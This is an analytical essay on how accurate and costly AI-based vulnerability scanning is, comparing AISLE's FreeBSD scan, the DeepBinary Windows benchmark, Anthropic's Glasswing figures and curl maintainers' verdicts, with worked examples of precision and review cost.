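In the tests on excerpts, files and repositories, someone already knew of a flaw before the model searched. A few researchers have also run models over whole codebases to look for unreported flaws. These searches cover sound and flawed code in their natural proportions, so the share of reports that are correct is the real precision and needs no adjustment for the base rate.

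### AISLE's scan of the FreeBSD kernel

In April 2026, after trying his scanner on known flaws, Fort ran it on the entire FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. He left out only files unlikely to contain code and files too long for a small model to handle well. He used GPT-5.4 nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, for every step, including the review rounds that discard weak findings.

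The scan took ten hours, and hundreds of findings survived the review rounds. Fort warns that many of these could be wrong, because the same tiny model had reviewed them. He sorted them by the scanner's confidence scores and used coding assistants to check which of the top 30 to 40 were right. He doesn't name the models behind those assistants, but they were presumably much stronger than GPT-5.4 nano.

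Fort wrote that "a number of these" were real bugs, and he listed two as confirmed. The public exchange on FreeBSD's mailing list is less definite. Macklem (2026), who maintains the code, agreed in *Re* to commit a fix for one and said he would look at fixing the other later. He thought neither was likely to cause serious trouble. Both bugs are in the file that contained the FreeBSD flaw from Anthropic's announcement. Fort had already used that file to test the scanner, so his team may have found it easier to judge findings there than elsewhere.

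A third finding, a memory-safety bug about 26 years old in the kernel's networking code, looked more serious. FreeBSD's security team was still investigating it when Fort published. On 30 June, FreeBSD (2026) issued an advisory for a flaw in its network address translation code and credited Fort along with finders at Tencent and UC Berkeley. The flaw fits Fort's description because it involves unsafe memory handling in networking code and affects only some configurations. AISLE's *CVE-2026-49420*, a catalogue entry for the flaw, rates its severity at 9.8 out of 10. This is probably the bug Fort described, but we can't be certain because neither document mentions the cheap scan. If it is the same bug, a model costing $0.20 per million input tokens pointed to a critical flaw in a major operating system.

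AISLE's other FreeBSD results from that spring shouldn't be added to the scan's total. In *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days*, Fort describes three flaws that FreeBSD fixed in April, but an AISLE researcher found them with the company's own AI system, and two are in a program outside the kernel. Fort also mentions more than ten further findings awaiting disclosure but doesn't say how AISLE found them. AISLE has written that it matched Mythos on FreeBSD "despite using far cheaper models", but that could describe almost any model on sale at the time, since even Claude Opus 4.6 cost a fifth as much as Mythos by Fort's estimate.

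### What can be calculated from the scan

Two bugs among 30 to 40 reviewed findings give a precision of about 5% to 7%. The result changes with what counts as real:

| Counted as real | If Fort reviewed 40 | If Fort reviewed 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the bug whose fix the maintainer accepted | 2.5% | 3.3% |
| Both bugs that Fort lists as confirmed | 5% | 6.7% |
| Those two and the networking bug | 7.5% | 10% |

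The middle row is best read as a minimum, because Fort didn't say what happened to other bugs he reported. The row also counts the two bugs as separate findings, although both are in one function and may have come from a single finding.

The precision of the several hundred unreviewed findings is unknown. They scored lower, so they are probably less likely to be real, but nobody has shown that a small model's confidence scores are reliable. In clearbluejar's rerun of the scanner, the review rounds removed 127 of Gemma 4 31B's 157 candidates, and almost all of the remaining 30 were false alarms.

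The scan also doesn't give a recall figure, because nobody knows how many flaws the kernel contained. The scanner did poorly on known OpenSSL flaws, which suggests that it missed many in the kernel.

The scan helps estimate how often a small model flags ordinary code, which the excerpt tests couldn't do. If "hundreds" means fewer than a thousand, under 3% of the 35,000 files had a finding that remained after review. The rate was far higher on the repaired FreeBSD function, where 67% of runs raised false alarms, but the scanner filters its findings and the models in that test did not.

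Someone who runs the scanner on a different project may not get a list as short as Fort's. At the rate per file in clearbluejar's rerun, his two models would have left about 15,000 to 21,000 findings in the whole kernel. Perhaps the code he chose, which handles network requests, looks more suspicious than most, or perhaps GPT-5.4 nano is more selective than his models.

Fort asked whether a simple system could find real vulnerabilities across an entire codebase without being told where to look, and answered "emphatically yes". His answer is right for real bugs, but whether it holds for vulnerabilities depends mostly on the networking flaw. In both cases, people with stronger tools had to pick the real findings out of the list.

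### How often are reports wrong on real projects?

A much larger collection of reports comes from Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale*, who first posted their study in January and later added newer models. They ran 11 tools of three kinds on 24 open-source projects or parts of projects, looking for one type of flaw in each:

- Five specialized detectors, which use a language model inside a fixed series of analysis steps.
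- Two general coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which decide for themselves what to read and which commands to run.
- Four traditional analyzers, which check code against rules that people wrote.

The researchers kept up to 300 reports per tool and project, 6,442 in all, and had Codex label each one true or false. They checked 621 of the labels by hand and agreed with 94% of them. By this count, 5,896 reports, or 92%, were false. A few tools with many reports dominate that total, so each tool's false discovery rate, the share of its reports that are false, is more useful. Where the table gives two rates, the researchers ran the tool with an older model and then with GPT-5.4.

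| Tool | Model | C and C++ | Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 9% | 32% |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.6 | 74% | 82% |
| RepoAudit (specialized) | Sonnet 3.5, then GPT-5.4 | 93%, then 95% | not run |
| KNighter (specialized) | o3-mini, then GPT-5.4 | 81%, then 96% | not run |
| IRIS (specialized) | GPT-4, then GPT-5.4 | not run | 98%, then 79% |
| INFERROI (specialized) | GPT-4, then GPT-5.4 | not run | 96%, then 96% |
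| LLMDFA (specialized) | GPT-4, then GPT-5.4 | not run | 100%, then 100% |
| CodeQL (traditional) | none | 86% | 77% |
| Clang Static Analyzer (traditional) | none | 86% | not run |
| SpotBugs (traditional) | none | not run | 86% |
| Semgrep (traditional) | none | 100% | 93% |

Codex did best, although it also did the labelling. This is less of a concern because Codex made only 44 reports, few enough per project that the hand-checked sample should have included all of them. But with so few reports, its false-report rates are imprecise. The 9% for C and C++ is 2 false reports out of 22, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 29%.

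Reporting very little doesn't seem to be the main explanation for the low false discovery rate here. On a separate set of 265 known flaws, Codex found 62% and Claude Code found 72%, far more than any traditional analyzer. Claude Code also raised many more false alarms than Codex, which is the usual trade-off between sensitivity and specificity. Model charges came to about $4 per real report with Codex and $8 with Claude Code.

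Li and colleagues suggest that Codex did better because it did more work for each report, making 32 tool calls per report to Claude Code's 21. But Claude Code made nearly twice as many calls in total, so Codex's higher ratio may only mean that it had a higher threshold for reporting.

The results broadly support Fort's argument that the system matters more than the model, although it is awkward for the argument that the system designed specifically for security, RepoAudit, did worse. RepoAudit and Codex both used GPT-5.4 on the same C and C++ code, but 95% of RepoAudit's reports were false, compared with 9% of Codex's. RepoAudit also found only 2 of 110 known C and C++ flaws.

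Most models in this study were not weak. The closest thing to a test of a cheap model is KNighter, which uses a model to write rules for a traditional analyzer. With o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, it made 48 reports, 9 of them real. With GPT-5.4, it made 270 reports, 12 of them real. Switching to the stronger model added three real reports and 219 false ones. KNighter is only one tool, and all but five of those reports came from one part of the Linux kernel, so the result shows only that a better model doesn't always produce fewer false alarms.

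### Seven models search Windows without hints

The DeepBinary benchmark, which supplied the earlier count of flawed functions in Windows, compares cheap and expensive models more directly. Kim and colleagues gave each model one compiled component at a time, with tools for reading machine code and watching the kernel run. The models had no source code and no hints about where to look or what kind of flaw to expect. Each could write up to three million tokens per component.

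For each flaw it reported, a model had to supply a program that crashed Windows and explain what caused the crash. An automated system then ran the program on four fresh virtual machines. GPT-6 Sol judged whether the explanation matched the crash and whether the flaw had already been reported. People corrected 10 of its 334 verdicts.

| Model | Weights | Reports | Unique flaws | Precision | Model charges | Charge per unique flaw |
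|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | closed | 138 | 116 | 84% | $4,318 | $37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 65 | 56 | 86% | $9,788 | $175 |
| Grok 4.7 | closed | 42 | 25 | 60% | $4,120 | $165 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | open | 24 | 19 | 79% | $208 | $11 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 32 | 15 | 47% | $2,478 | $165 |
| GLM 5.3 | open | 26 | 13 | 50% | $5,020 | $386 |
| GPT-6 Luna | closed | 7 | 4 | 57% | $92 | $23 |

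Open-weight models were not always cheap to run. GLM 5.3 cost more than GPT-6 Sol and found about a ninth as many flaws. Only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Luna were cheap, and their results were very different. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is not especially weak, since it has the highest reported score of the seven models on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. It is much stronger than GPT-OSS-20b, the small model in the April dispute.

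DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 19 flaws and GPT-6 Sol found 116, but DeepSeek's cost per flaw was less than a third of GPT-6 Sol's. Nine of the flaws DeepSeek found were in the two most serious classes, compared with 24 of those GPT-6 Sol found.

Much of that gap comes from the three components that read disk images, where flaws are unusually common. GPT-6 Sol found 99 flaws in them and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 11. In the other nine components, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each found 17 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 8. These numbers are small, but they suggest that the strongest model's advantage was largest where flaws were common.

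Fort's case for cheap models relies on coverage, but the results here are less favorable to it. GLM 5.3 opened 113 of the 154 functions known to be flawed but reported flaws in only 13. Claude Opus 5 opened fewer, 90, and reported flaws in 52. Across all the searches, there was almost no correlation between how many functions a model read and how many flaws it found.

It is unclear whether GLM 5.3 missed the flaws or identified them as possible flaws but failed to trigger a crash. It ran nearly as many experiments as GPT-6 Sol (about 12,600 compared with 13,300), but they produced 76 crashes compared with 431.

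The models had equal budgets in tokens rather than money, which may understate what cheap models can find for the same money. For what GPT-6 Sol cost, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash could have repeated its search about 20 times. Letting one search run longer doesn't look promising, because the model found 10 flaws in the first third of its budget, 7 in the second and 2 in the last. Fresh searches might turn up different flaws, as repeated passes did in HoF-Bench, but Kim and colleagues ran each model only once per component, so we can't tell from their data.

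The comparison has other weaknesses. An OpenAI grant supported the experiments, and an OpenAI model both won and served as the judge. The open-weight models worked inside Codex, OpenAI's agent, which may not suit them. But the crashes are hard to dispute. When the researchers tested the judge on cases with known answers, Claude Opus 5 nearly always agreed with the judge.

Unlike AISLE's scan, DeepBinary also gives some idea of recall. Even GPT-6 Sol found only 37 (16%) of the 228 vulnerabilities that Microsoft later fixed.

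### Fewer discoveries or more false alarms?

On the excerpt tests, small models detected flaws well but also flagged a lot of sound code. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did almost the opposite on DeepBinary, where its precision was close to GPT-6 Sol's (79% against 84%) but it found 97 fewer flaws. When a model has to demonstrate every claim, it usually doesn't report a suspected flaw that it can't turn into a crash, so a cheaper model's shortfall can appear as missed flaws instead of false alarms.

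The best support for this comes from a second experiment, in which Kim and colleagues made GPT-6 Sol's task harder. The model found fewer flaws, but its reports were no less reliable. Without the names that Microsoft publishes for parts of its code, it found 37% fewer flaws, and 92% of its reports were correct and new. Without its main tool for reading machine code, it found 67% fewer, and all 23 of its reports were correct and new.

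The other models fit the pattern less well. Grok 4.7, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna had precision between 47% and 60%. Excluding duplicates, 5% of the reports from GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 failed validation, compared with 36% of those from the other five models.

Of the 58 rejected reports, 33 lacked a required file or contained a program that the judge could not build, so their rejection doesn't show that they were false alarms. In another 24, the program built but caused no crash that the judge could verify, and in one the explanation was wrong. The judge rejected ten of Kimi K3's reports because their programs took too long to build. If all ten had described real, new flaws, Kimi K3's precision would have been 78% instead of 47%. Some of the ten may not have, but the published precision probably understates the model's reliability.

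Reports also got worse as models ran out of things to find. The share of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's reports that were both correct and new fell from 10 of 10 in the first third of its budget to 2 of 6 in the last third. Grok 4.7's share fell from 18 of 18 to 1 of 12. A user who keeps a cheap model searching to make up for its lower yield may therefore get more bad reports.

Outside DeepBinary, the support is indirect. In Anthropic's entry-point test, the weaker models caused fewer than half as many crashes as Mythos Preview. This is the same kind of shortfall, but the test counted only crashes, so it can't show false alarms. Nearly all of clearbluejar's findings were false, which shows what can happen when cheap models don't have to demonstrate anything. But his models were much weaker than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and had far fewer tools, so the requirement to cause a crash can't explain all of the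 difference. Codex's low false discovery rate on C and C++ code also shows that a capable agent can sometimes be precise without having to prove its claims.

DeepBinary required every model to produce a crash, so it can't show how many false alarms DeepSeek V4.1 Flash would have raised without that rule. To separate the rule's effect from the model's, researchers would have to run the same cheap model on the same code with and without the rule.

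## How far do successive checks remove false alarms?

DeepBinary required each model to support its bug reports with a crash, and Fort's scanner put its findings through several rounds of review. Both are cascades, in which each stage tests only what the previous stage flagged. A cascade can turn a poor detector into a useful system if the later stages reject the false alarms from earlier ones.

### How the rates multiply

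A flawed function gets through a cascade only if every stage flags it, and so does a sound one. For three stages with sensitivities s₁, s₂ and s₃ and false positive rates f₁, f₂ and f₃:

overall sensitivity = s₁ × s₂ × s₃

overall false positive rate = f₁ × f₂ × f₃

final odds = prior odds × (s₁ / f₁) × (s₂ / f₂) × (s₃ / f₃)

The last line multiplies the prior odds by each stage's likelihood ratio. Each rate applies only to code that every earlier stage flagged, so f₂ is the share of the first stage's false alarms that the second stage also flags. This can be very different from the share of all sound code that the second stage flags.

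This example reuses the invented codebase of 100 flawed functions and 999,900 sound ones, and all its rates are invented too. A model scans every function, a model reviews the alarms, and an execution-based check then runs the program to see whether each reported flaw really occurs.

| Stage | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Likelihood ratio | Real flaws left | False alarms left | Precision |
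|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First scan | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| Model review | 80% | 10% | 8 | 72 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| Execution-based check | 70% | 0.1% | 700 | about 50 | about 10 | 83% |

The three likelihood ratios multiply to 50,400, which turns odds of 1 to 9,999 into about 5 to 1. Before the final check, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the review has removed 90% of the false ones. The final check raises the odds the most, but it is precise only when it follows the other two. If it examined all million functions on its own, it would confirm 70 flaws along with about 1,000 false alarms, a precision of under 7%.

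The cascade also loses half the flaws. The first scan misses 10, the review discards 18, and the final check fails to confirm about 22. Later stages can't recover flaws that earlier ones dropped, so every extra check raises precision but loses more flaws. A fourth check with 90% sensitivity and a 10% false positive rate would remove nine false alarms, raising precision from 83% to 98%, but it would also lose another five flaws.

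### When the reviewer makes the same mistakes

Suppose the scanning model and the reviewing model, tested separately, each wrongly flag 10% of sound functions. If their mistakes are independent, the reviewer removes nine in ten false alarms, as in the table. But both models might flag the same 10%, in which case the reviewer would approve all 99,990 false alarms. Separate tests would not reveal this overlap, because each model's false positive rate would still be 10%.

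In that case the execution-based check receives 99,990 false alarms and lets about 100 through. With about 50 real flaws left, precision is about 34% instead of 83%. The review now lowers precision, because it still discards a fifth of the real flaws. Skipping it would leave 63 real flaws and 100 false alarms, a precision of 39%.

Overlap does less harm on flawed code, because a reviewer that misses mostly the flaws the first model also missed will discard fewer of the flaws the first model found. If the reviewer can recognize 80 of the 100 flaws, and the first model found all of those 80, then 80 pass the review instead of 72.

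Real reviewers' errors probably fall between independence and complete overlap. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tenth of the false alarms come from code that the model misjudges every time, and that the rest are random errors, each with a 10% chance of recurring in any review. The table compares this model with one whose errors are all random.

| Rounds of review | False alarms if all errors are chance | False alarms if a tenth always recur |
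|---|---|---|
| None | 99,990 | 99,990 |
| One | 9,999 | 18,998 |
| Two | 1,000 | 10,899 |
| Three | 100 | 10,089 |

The first round removes many false alarms in both columns. After that, the count barely falls in the model with persistent errors, and it never falls below 9,999 however many rounds are added.

A model is bad at catching the kind of false alarm it raises itself, because whatever made the code look dangerous the first time is still there when it checks. GPT-OSS-20b reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function in all three of Fort's runs, so asking it again would have produced the same false alarm. In clearbluejar's rerun, Gemma 4 31B reviewed its own findings, and almost all the ones it kept were false.

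A second test is stronger when it uses information the first one lacked. Most of the false findings that Liu and Böhme examined by hand described a danger that code elsewhere prevented. A reviewer who reads only the flagged function will tend to repeat that mistake, while one who can read the rest of the program may not. Using another company's model also helps, but only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes, and someone has to measure that on the alarms themselves.

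In the final step of Anthropic's April system, Carlini and colleagues also had another copy of Mythos Preview judge whether each bug report was "real and interesting". They describe this step mainly as a way to remove valid but minor bugs. The system relied more on running the program to filter out bugs that didn't exist.

### What running the program can confirm

Many serious flaws in programs written in languages such as C are memory errors, in which the program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. Tools such as AddressSanitizer add checks to a program that stop it and report the error when this happens. When a model flags a possible memory error, it can supply an input that should trigger the error, and the system runs the program on that input. If the flaw doesn't exist, there is no bad memory access for the tool to report.

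AddressSanitizer makes a good second test because its result depends on what the program does when it runs. Code that merely looks dangerous can lead two models in a row to report a bug, but it won't make AddressSanitizer report an error that never occurs. There is therefore little reason to expect its mistakes to overlap with the model's.

Carlini and colleagues write that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". Their evidence is that Anthropic sent 112 Firefox bugs to the browser's developers, who confirmed every one. Opus 4.6 found those bugs, so the result is stronger evidence about the method than about Mythos Preview. Even with no false reports in 112, the true rate could be as high as 2.6%, which would still be excellent for any scanner. They also write that they had not yet found a false positive in FFmpeg, a widely used media library, where they relied on the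 same kind of check.

A crash proves that an error occurred under the test's conditions, but not that the software is vulnerable. The test may call a function in a way that no real application would, or the crash may be useless to an attacker. An agent can also misread the evidence, as when Dolan-Gavitt's agent read a file on its own machine and reported a break-in. This is why the final check in the invented example has a false positive rate of 0.1% instead of zero.

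The bigger limitation is that many vulnerabilities involve no memory error. A program may accept the wrong password, skip a permission check or trust the wrong server while running smoothly. Running it can show what it does, but somebody still has to know what it was supposed to do. Other flaws appear only with unusual hardware, settings or timing that the test environment lacks. A failed attempt to trigger a flaw is therefore weak evidence that the code is sound.

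Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the file-transfer program curl, reports in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg* that the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, and that 14 of them came from mistakes that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented. That 17% is a fair rough estimate of the share that a memory checker could confirm.

Suppose the invented codebase had the same mix, and the execution-based check could confirm 70% of memory errors and nothing else. It would confirm about 9 of the 72 flaws that reached it, instead of 50. Precision would fall from 83% to 47%, because the same 10 false alarms would remain. A system can avoid this by using other checks for other kinds of flaw, but those checks usually depend more on human or model judgement.

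### What Anthropic's 90.6% measures

In May 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave figures for its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. They can be laid out as a cascade:

| Step | Findings | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of all severities | 23,019 | |
| Model's rating is high or critical | 6,202 | 27% |
| People have assessed the finding | 1,752 | 28% |
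| Finding is real | 1,587 | 90.6% |
| Severity is high or critical on review | 1,094 | 69% |

Six outside security firms did nearly all the assessments, and Anthropic did a few. The assessors reproduced each problem and judged its severity again.

Some of these steps don't test whether a finding is true. The model's severity rating sorts findings by importance. The count falls from 6,202 to 1,752 because people had assessed only that many, not because they had rejected the other 4,450.

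The 90.6% is a precision, meaning the share of assessed findings that turned out to be real. The model had rated all of these findings high or critical. Anthropic calls the figure a true positive rate, which is confusing because statisticians normally use that term for sensitivity, the share of all the flaws in those projects that the model found. Nobody knows how many flaws there were. The 1,587 real findings would be 79% of the total if the projects contained 2,000 such flaws and under 2% if they contained 100,000, but the precision would be 90.6% in both cases.

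The figure doesn't show the model's raw false alarms either. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or vulnerability hypothesis that Claude produced, before any triage, so candidates are counted before any human check. But in the system Carlini and colleagues described, the model tested suspected bugs by running the program before it wrote a report. A suspected bug that it dropped during a run may never have been counted as a candidate.

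The figures suggest that the whole system has a very low false positive rate. At 90.6% precision, about 580 of the 6,202 findings would be false. If the projects contained 10 million sound functions (an invented number), that would be about one false report for every 17,000 sound functions. It is unclear how much of this low rate comes from the model's judgement and how much from running the code. In the invented cascade, the final precision was 83% even though 99.9% of the first scan's alarms were false.

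Anthropic also projected that the scan would yield nearly 3,900 confirmed high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Reviewers had confirmed 62.4% of the assessed findings at that level, and Anthropic applied that rate to all 6,202. The projection works only if the findings still waiting resemble those already assessed. It also leaves out the 16,817 candidates that the model rated medium or low, none of which are among the 1,752 assessed. If only half of those 16,817 were real (another invented figure), the precision for all candidates would be about 61%.

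The model's severity ratings were less reliable than its findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues reported that reviewers had agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, reviewers had downgraded 493 of the 1,587 real findings, or 31%, to below high severity. The two measures differ slightly, but if the April rate had held, a system that sent its most severe findings to reviewers should have had fewer downgraded.

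### How far this answers Schneier and Lie

In their April essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Lie asked for the false alarm rate of Mythos's unfiltered output and described the 198 severity checks as "impressive, but incomplete". They noted that other models that catch nearly every real bug also report nonexistent flaws in repaired code, and they called for mandatory disclosure of aggregate performance figures.

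The May figures answer part of this. Most of the findings that people had assessed were real flaws, so the examples Anthropic showcased weren't rare successes among mostly false alarms. But the figures describe filtered output. The filtered rate is more useful to a company deciding whether to use the whole system, while someone comparing Mythos with a small model needs the unfiltered rate, or at least both models' results in the same system. Anthropic also reports that Cloudflare, one of its partners, considers the model's false positive rate better than that of human testers, but gives no number.

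Later updates have added more findings but have not filled this gap. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had been able to review about 6,000. By 2 November, Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) listed 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and found 6,009 (94.2%) to be real.

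The rise from 90.6% to 94.2% isn't evidence that the model improved, because the November figure covers all severities and several Claude models, while the May figure covers only findings from Mythos Preview that it rated high or critical. People had still reviewed only 17% of the candidates. If every unreviewed candidate were false, the overall precision would be 16%, and if every one were real, it would be 99%. Neither extreme is likely, but the overall precision depends heavily on whether the reviewed findings are typical.

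Anthropic's definition of "real" is also generous. It includes bugs that somebody had already reported, and bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix because the project doesn't try to defend against them. These findings are correct in one sense, but the first kind isn't new and the second may not be a vulnerability. DeepBinary's precision figures, by contrast, counted only flaws that the model hadn't already reported. Anthropic describes the number of patches as a more reliable, though slow, measure of impact, and knew of 629 by November.

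VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, is more sceptical in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). It counted 419 withdrawn findings and more than 1,600 duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger, and questioned how the confirmation rate could have risen at the same time. It took the duplicates as a sign that other people had found the flaws first, but Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a bug that Anthropic's own models had found more than once. A withdrawal can be a retracted finding, a known issue or an edited entry. These numbers therefore give more reason to doubt the totals than the precision, although a clear count of retracted findings would help.

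### What happened when Mythos and others scanned curl

Results from curl are especially useful because its maintainers, who have no stake in any of the scanners, decide what counts as a vulnerability. In May 2026, Stenberg reported the first Mythos scan of curl in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, published on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. Someone with access to the model had run it on about 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report.

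The report listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, curl's security team accepted one as low severity. Of the other four, three were false positives and one was an ordinary bug. Secondary accounts differ. In a forum comment, for instance, Fort counts four false positives by including the ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

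According to the report's note on method, the model had verified every candidate by inspecting the source code again. This second check used the same kind of judge as the first and missed the three false positives. All three were shortcomings already described in curl's documentation, so rereading the code was unlikely to expose the mistake.

Even counting the ordinary bug as real, two out of five is well below the 90.6% in Anthropic's figures. If nine in ten such claims were valid in curl, there would be a less than 1% chance of two or fewer valid claims out of five. The base rate may explain part of the gap. Other AI tools, including AISLE's, had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. With fewer flaws left to find, the same error rates give a lower precision. The standards also differed, as curl's maintainers asked whether each finding was a vulnerability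 in their project, while Anthropic's reviewers also counted bugs that maintainers wouldn't fix.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, at least judging by curl. He also expected more flaws to be found, and the next release, on 24 June, fixed 18 CVEs, then a record for curl. AISLE (2026) says that its system found six of them, including one that was over 25 years old. At least three of the six were errors in deciding which credentials, connection or server to trust, and a memory checker wouldn't detect such errors.

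If all 18 flaws were already in the code in May, the Mythos scan had found about 6% of them. The true share may be lower, because Stenberg reported ten new CVEs with the following release, one of them in a companion tool, and 22 more for the release planned for October, including one of high severity. That makes 50 across three releases. Some may have been in newer code, and any single search would have a low share because dozens of people with many tools contributed to the total. AISLE's six in June would be 12% of the 50.

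AISLE repeated the exercise in August. On 24 August, Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's Codex Security showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, writes that within days AISLE sent the project 29 reports, six of which became low-severity CVEs. This was a fairly clean test, since the empty results were public before AISLE ran its system.

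The curl case does show that a frontier model's failure to find flaws is weak evidence that code is sound. It is less informative about AISLE's accuracy, because Fort doesn't say what happened to the other 23 reports. The precision was 21% if none of them was a vulnerability, and higher if any were. AISLE doesn't name the models behind either set of six CVEs, so the case supports the claim that its whole system can find flaws that Mythos missed, but not that weak models can. Fort's score of "six to zero" also leaves out what Mythos reported, because the count starts after the project had fixed it.

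The most detailed public check of Anthropic's findings came in November. Curl had joined Anthropic's new scanning service, and on 5 November it received a single email disclosing 45 vulnerabilities, 44 of which Anthropic's analysis rated low. The findings came with reproducers, meaning files that demonstrate the reported behaviour. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the maintainers' verdicts:

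| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

An earlier count by VulnCheck, made while the maintainers were still working, had six confirmed vulnerabilities among 34 published reports.

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) pointed to a real problem, which is close to Anthropic's own confirmation rates. Only 11% were vulnerabilities by the maintainers' standard. The project had recently raised that standard, but Stenberg still thought the scanner classified bugs as vulnerabilities far too often. Ordinary bugs made up 80% of these findings, compared with about 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year. The reproducers could show that curl behaved as described, but the maintainers still had to decide whether that behavior could harm anyone.

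## What does a real finding cost, and is the sum different for attackers?

Curl's maintainers had to judge each of Anthropic's 45 findings themselves, and the price of a scan doesn't include their hours. The cost of a real finding has to include that work:

cost per confirmed finding = (scanning cost + cost of every check) / confirmed findings

A check can be a second model's review, an automatic test or an afternoon of an expert's work. Checking false alarms adds to the total cost without adding any real findings, so it raises the cost per real finding.

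### Cheap scanning, expensive checking

In the invented codebase, 100 of the million functions are flawed. The first scan from the last section catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the sound functions. Suppose scanning a function costs $0.001 and an expert's time to judge an alarm costs $100 (both prices are invented).

- Scanning costs 1,000,000 × $0.001, or $1,000.
- Reviewing the 100,080 alarms costs $10,008,000.
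- Dividing the total by the 90 real flaws gives about $111,000 each.

The formula splits into two parts:

cost per confirmed finding = price per scan / (sensitivity × prevalence) + price per review / precision

Finding one real flaw here costs $11 in scanning and $111,200 in review, because the model raises 1,112 alarms for each real flaw it flags and each alarm costs $100 to review. A free scanner would therefore save $11 per flaw, while halving the false positive rate would save about $55,500.

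The next scanner to compare costs 100 times as much per function but wrongly flags only 1% of sound functions. The last row of the table adds the other two stages of the invented cascade, at invented prices of $0.01 for a model's review and $1 for an execution-based check. People then review only the alarms that remain.

| | Cheap scanner | Costly scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Price per function | $0.001 | $0.10 |
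| False positive rate | 10% | 1% |
| Cost of scanning everything | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Cost per real flaw if people review every alarm | about $111,000 | about $12,300 |
| Cost per real flaw if automatic checks come first | about $360 | about $2,100 |

The cheap scanner costs nine times as much per flaw as the more expensive one when people review everything, but about a sixth as much when automatic checks remove most of the false alarms first. A low price per token therefore saves money only if most of the checking is automated. This favours Fort's approach for memory errors, which a system can confirm by running the program. The approach helps much less with flaws that need human judgement, which were about five in six of curl's vulnerabilities this year.

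The automatic checks also filter out some real flaws, leaving 50 instead of 90. Recovering the other 40 by having people review all the cheap scanner's alarms would cost about $10 million more, or roughly $250,000 per extra flaw.

Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, use the same formula for the cost of a validated finding. They argue that frontier and open-weight models should be compared by "total pipeline cost at a fixed quality target". A cheaper model with less precise alarms can make candidates cheaper to generate but validated findings more expensive. It may still save money as a first filter. The last two rows of the table hold quality fixed in this sense, because both scanners in each row end with the same number of confirmed flaws.

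### Prices that depend on hindsight

Published costs rarely meet that standard. The best-known is the under $50 spent on the run that found the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, a figure that Carlini and colleagues themselves qualified. That run was one of a thousand, which cost about $20 each on average.

Three different prices for the OpenBSD result are possible:

- Under $50, if someone already knows which run will succeed.
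- Just under $20,000, if that flaw is the only finding that counts.
- Roughly $417 to $833, if the search's other findings count equally. Pesoli and colleagues get this range by reading "several dozen" findings as 24 to 48.

All three cover only the model's work. Pesoli and colleagues point out that the published figures omit the hours spent on validation and the share of findings that were real vulnerabilities.

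Fort makes a related mistake when he compares costs in *System Over Model*. He says GPT-5.4 nano recovered the core of the FreeBSD flaw at $0.20 per million input tokens, and contrasts this with a "price tag in the tens of thousands of dollars" for Anthropic. That price tag seems to be the $20,000 spent searching OpenBSD, a different operating system, for unknown flaws. GPT-5.4 nano was examining a file known to contain the flaw. Pesoli and colleagues think this kind of replay is useful for regression testing but doesn't measure discovery. They would instead measure how much time and money a system spends before it reaches the right part of the code unguided.

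Fort's scan of the FreeBSD kernel avoids the hindsight problem because nobody told the scanner where to look. He puts the total API cost of a weekend's work at under $100, including that scan, a scan of the OpenBSD kernel and all the benchmark runs. He doesn't list the coding assistants that helped check the top 30 to 40 findings, the time of the people who used them, or the work of writing the scanner.

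If each of those reviews cost $100, reviewing cost $3,000 to $4,000 in total, at least 30 times the model bill, and the two or three real bugs cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000 each. At the same review price, Anthropic's OpenBSD search would have cost about $570 to $1,030 per real finding, if 90.6% of its 24 to 48 findings were real (the rate in Anthropic's May figures for other projects).

These estimates are too rough to rank the two systems. The codebases differ, the severity of most of the findings is unknown, and a different assumed price for review would change both results. They do show that a 200-fold difference in model spending can disappear when the cost of people's time is included.

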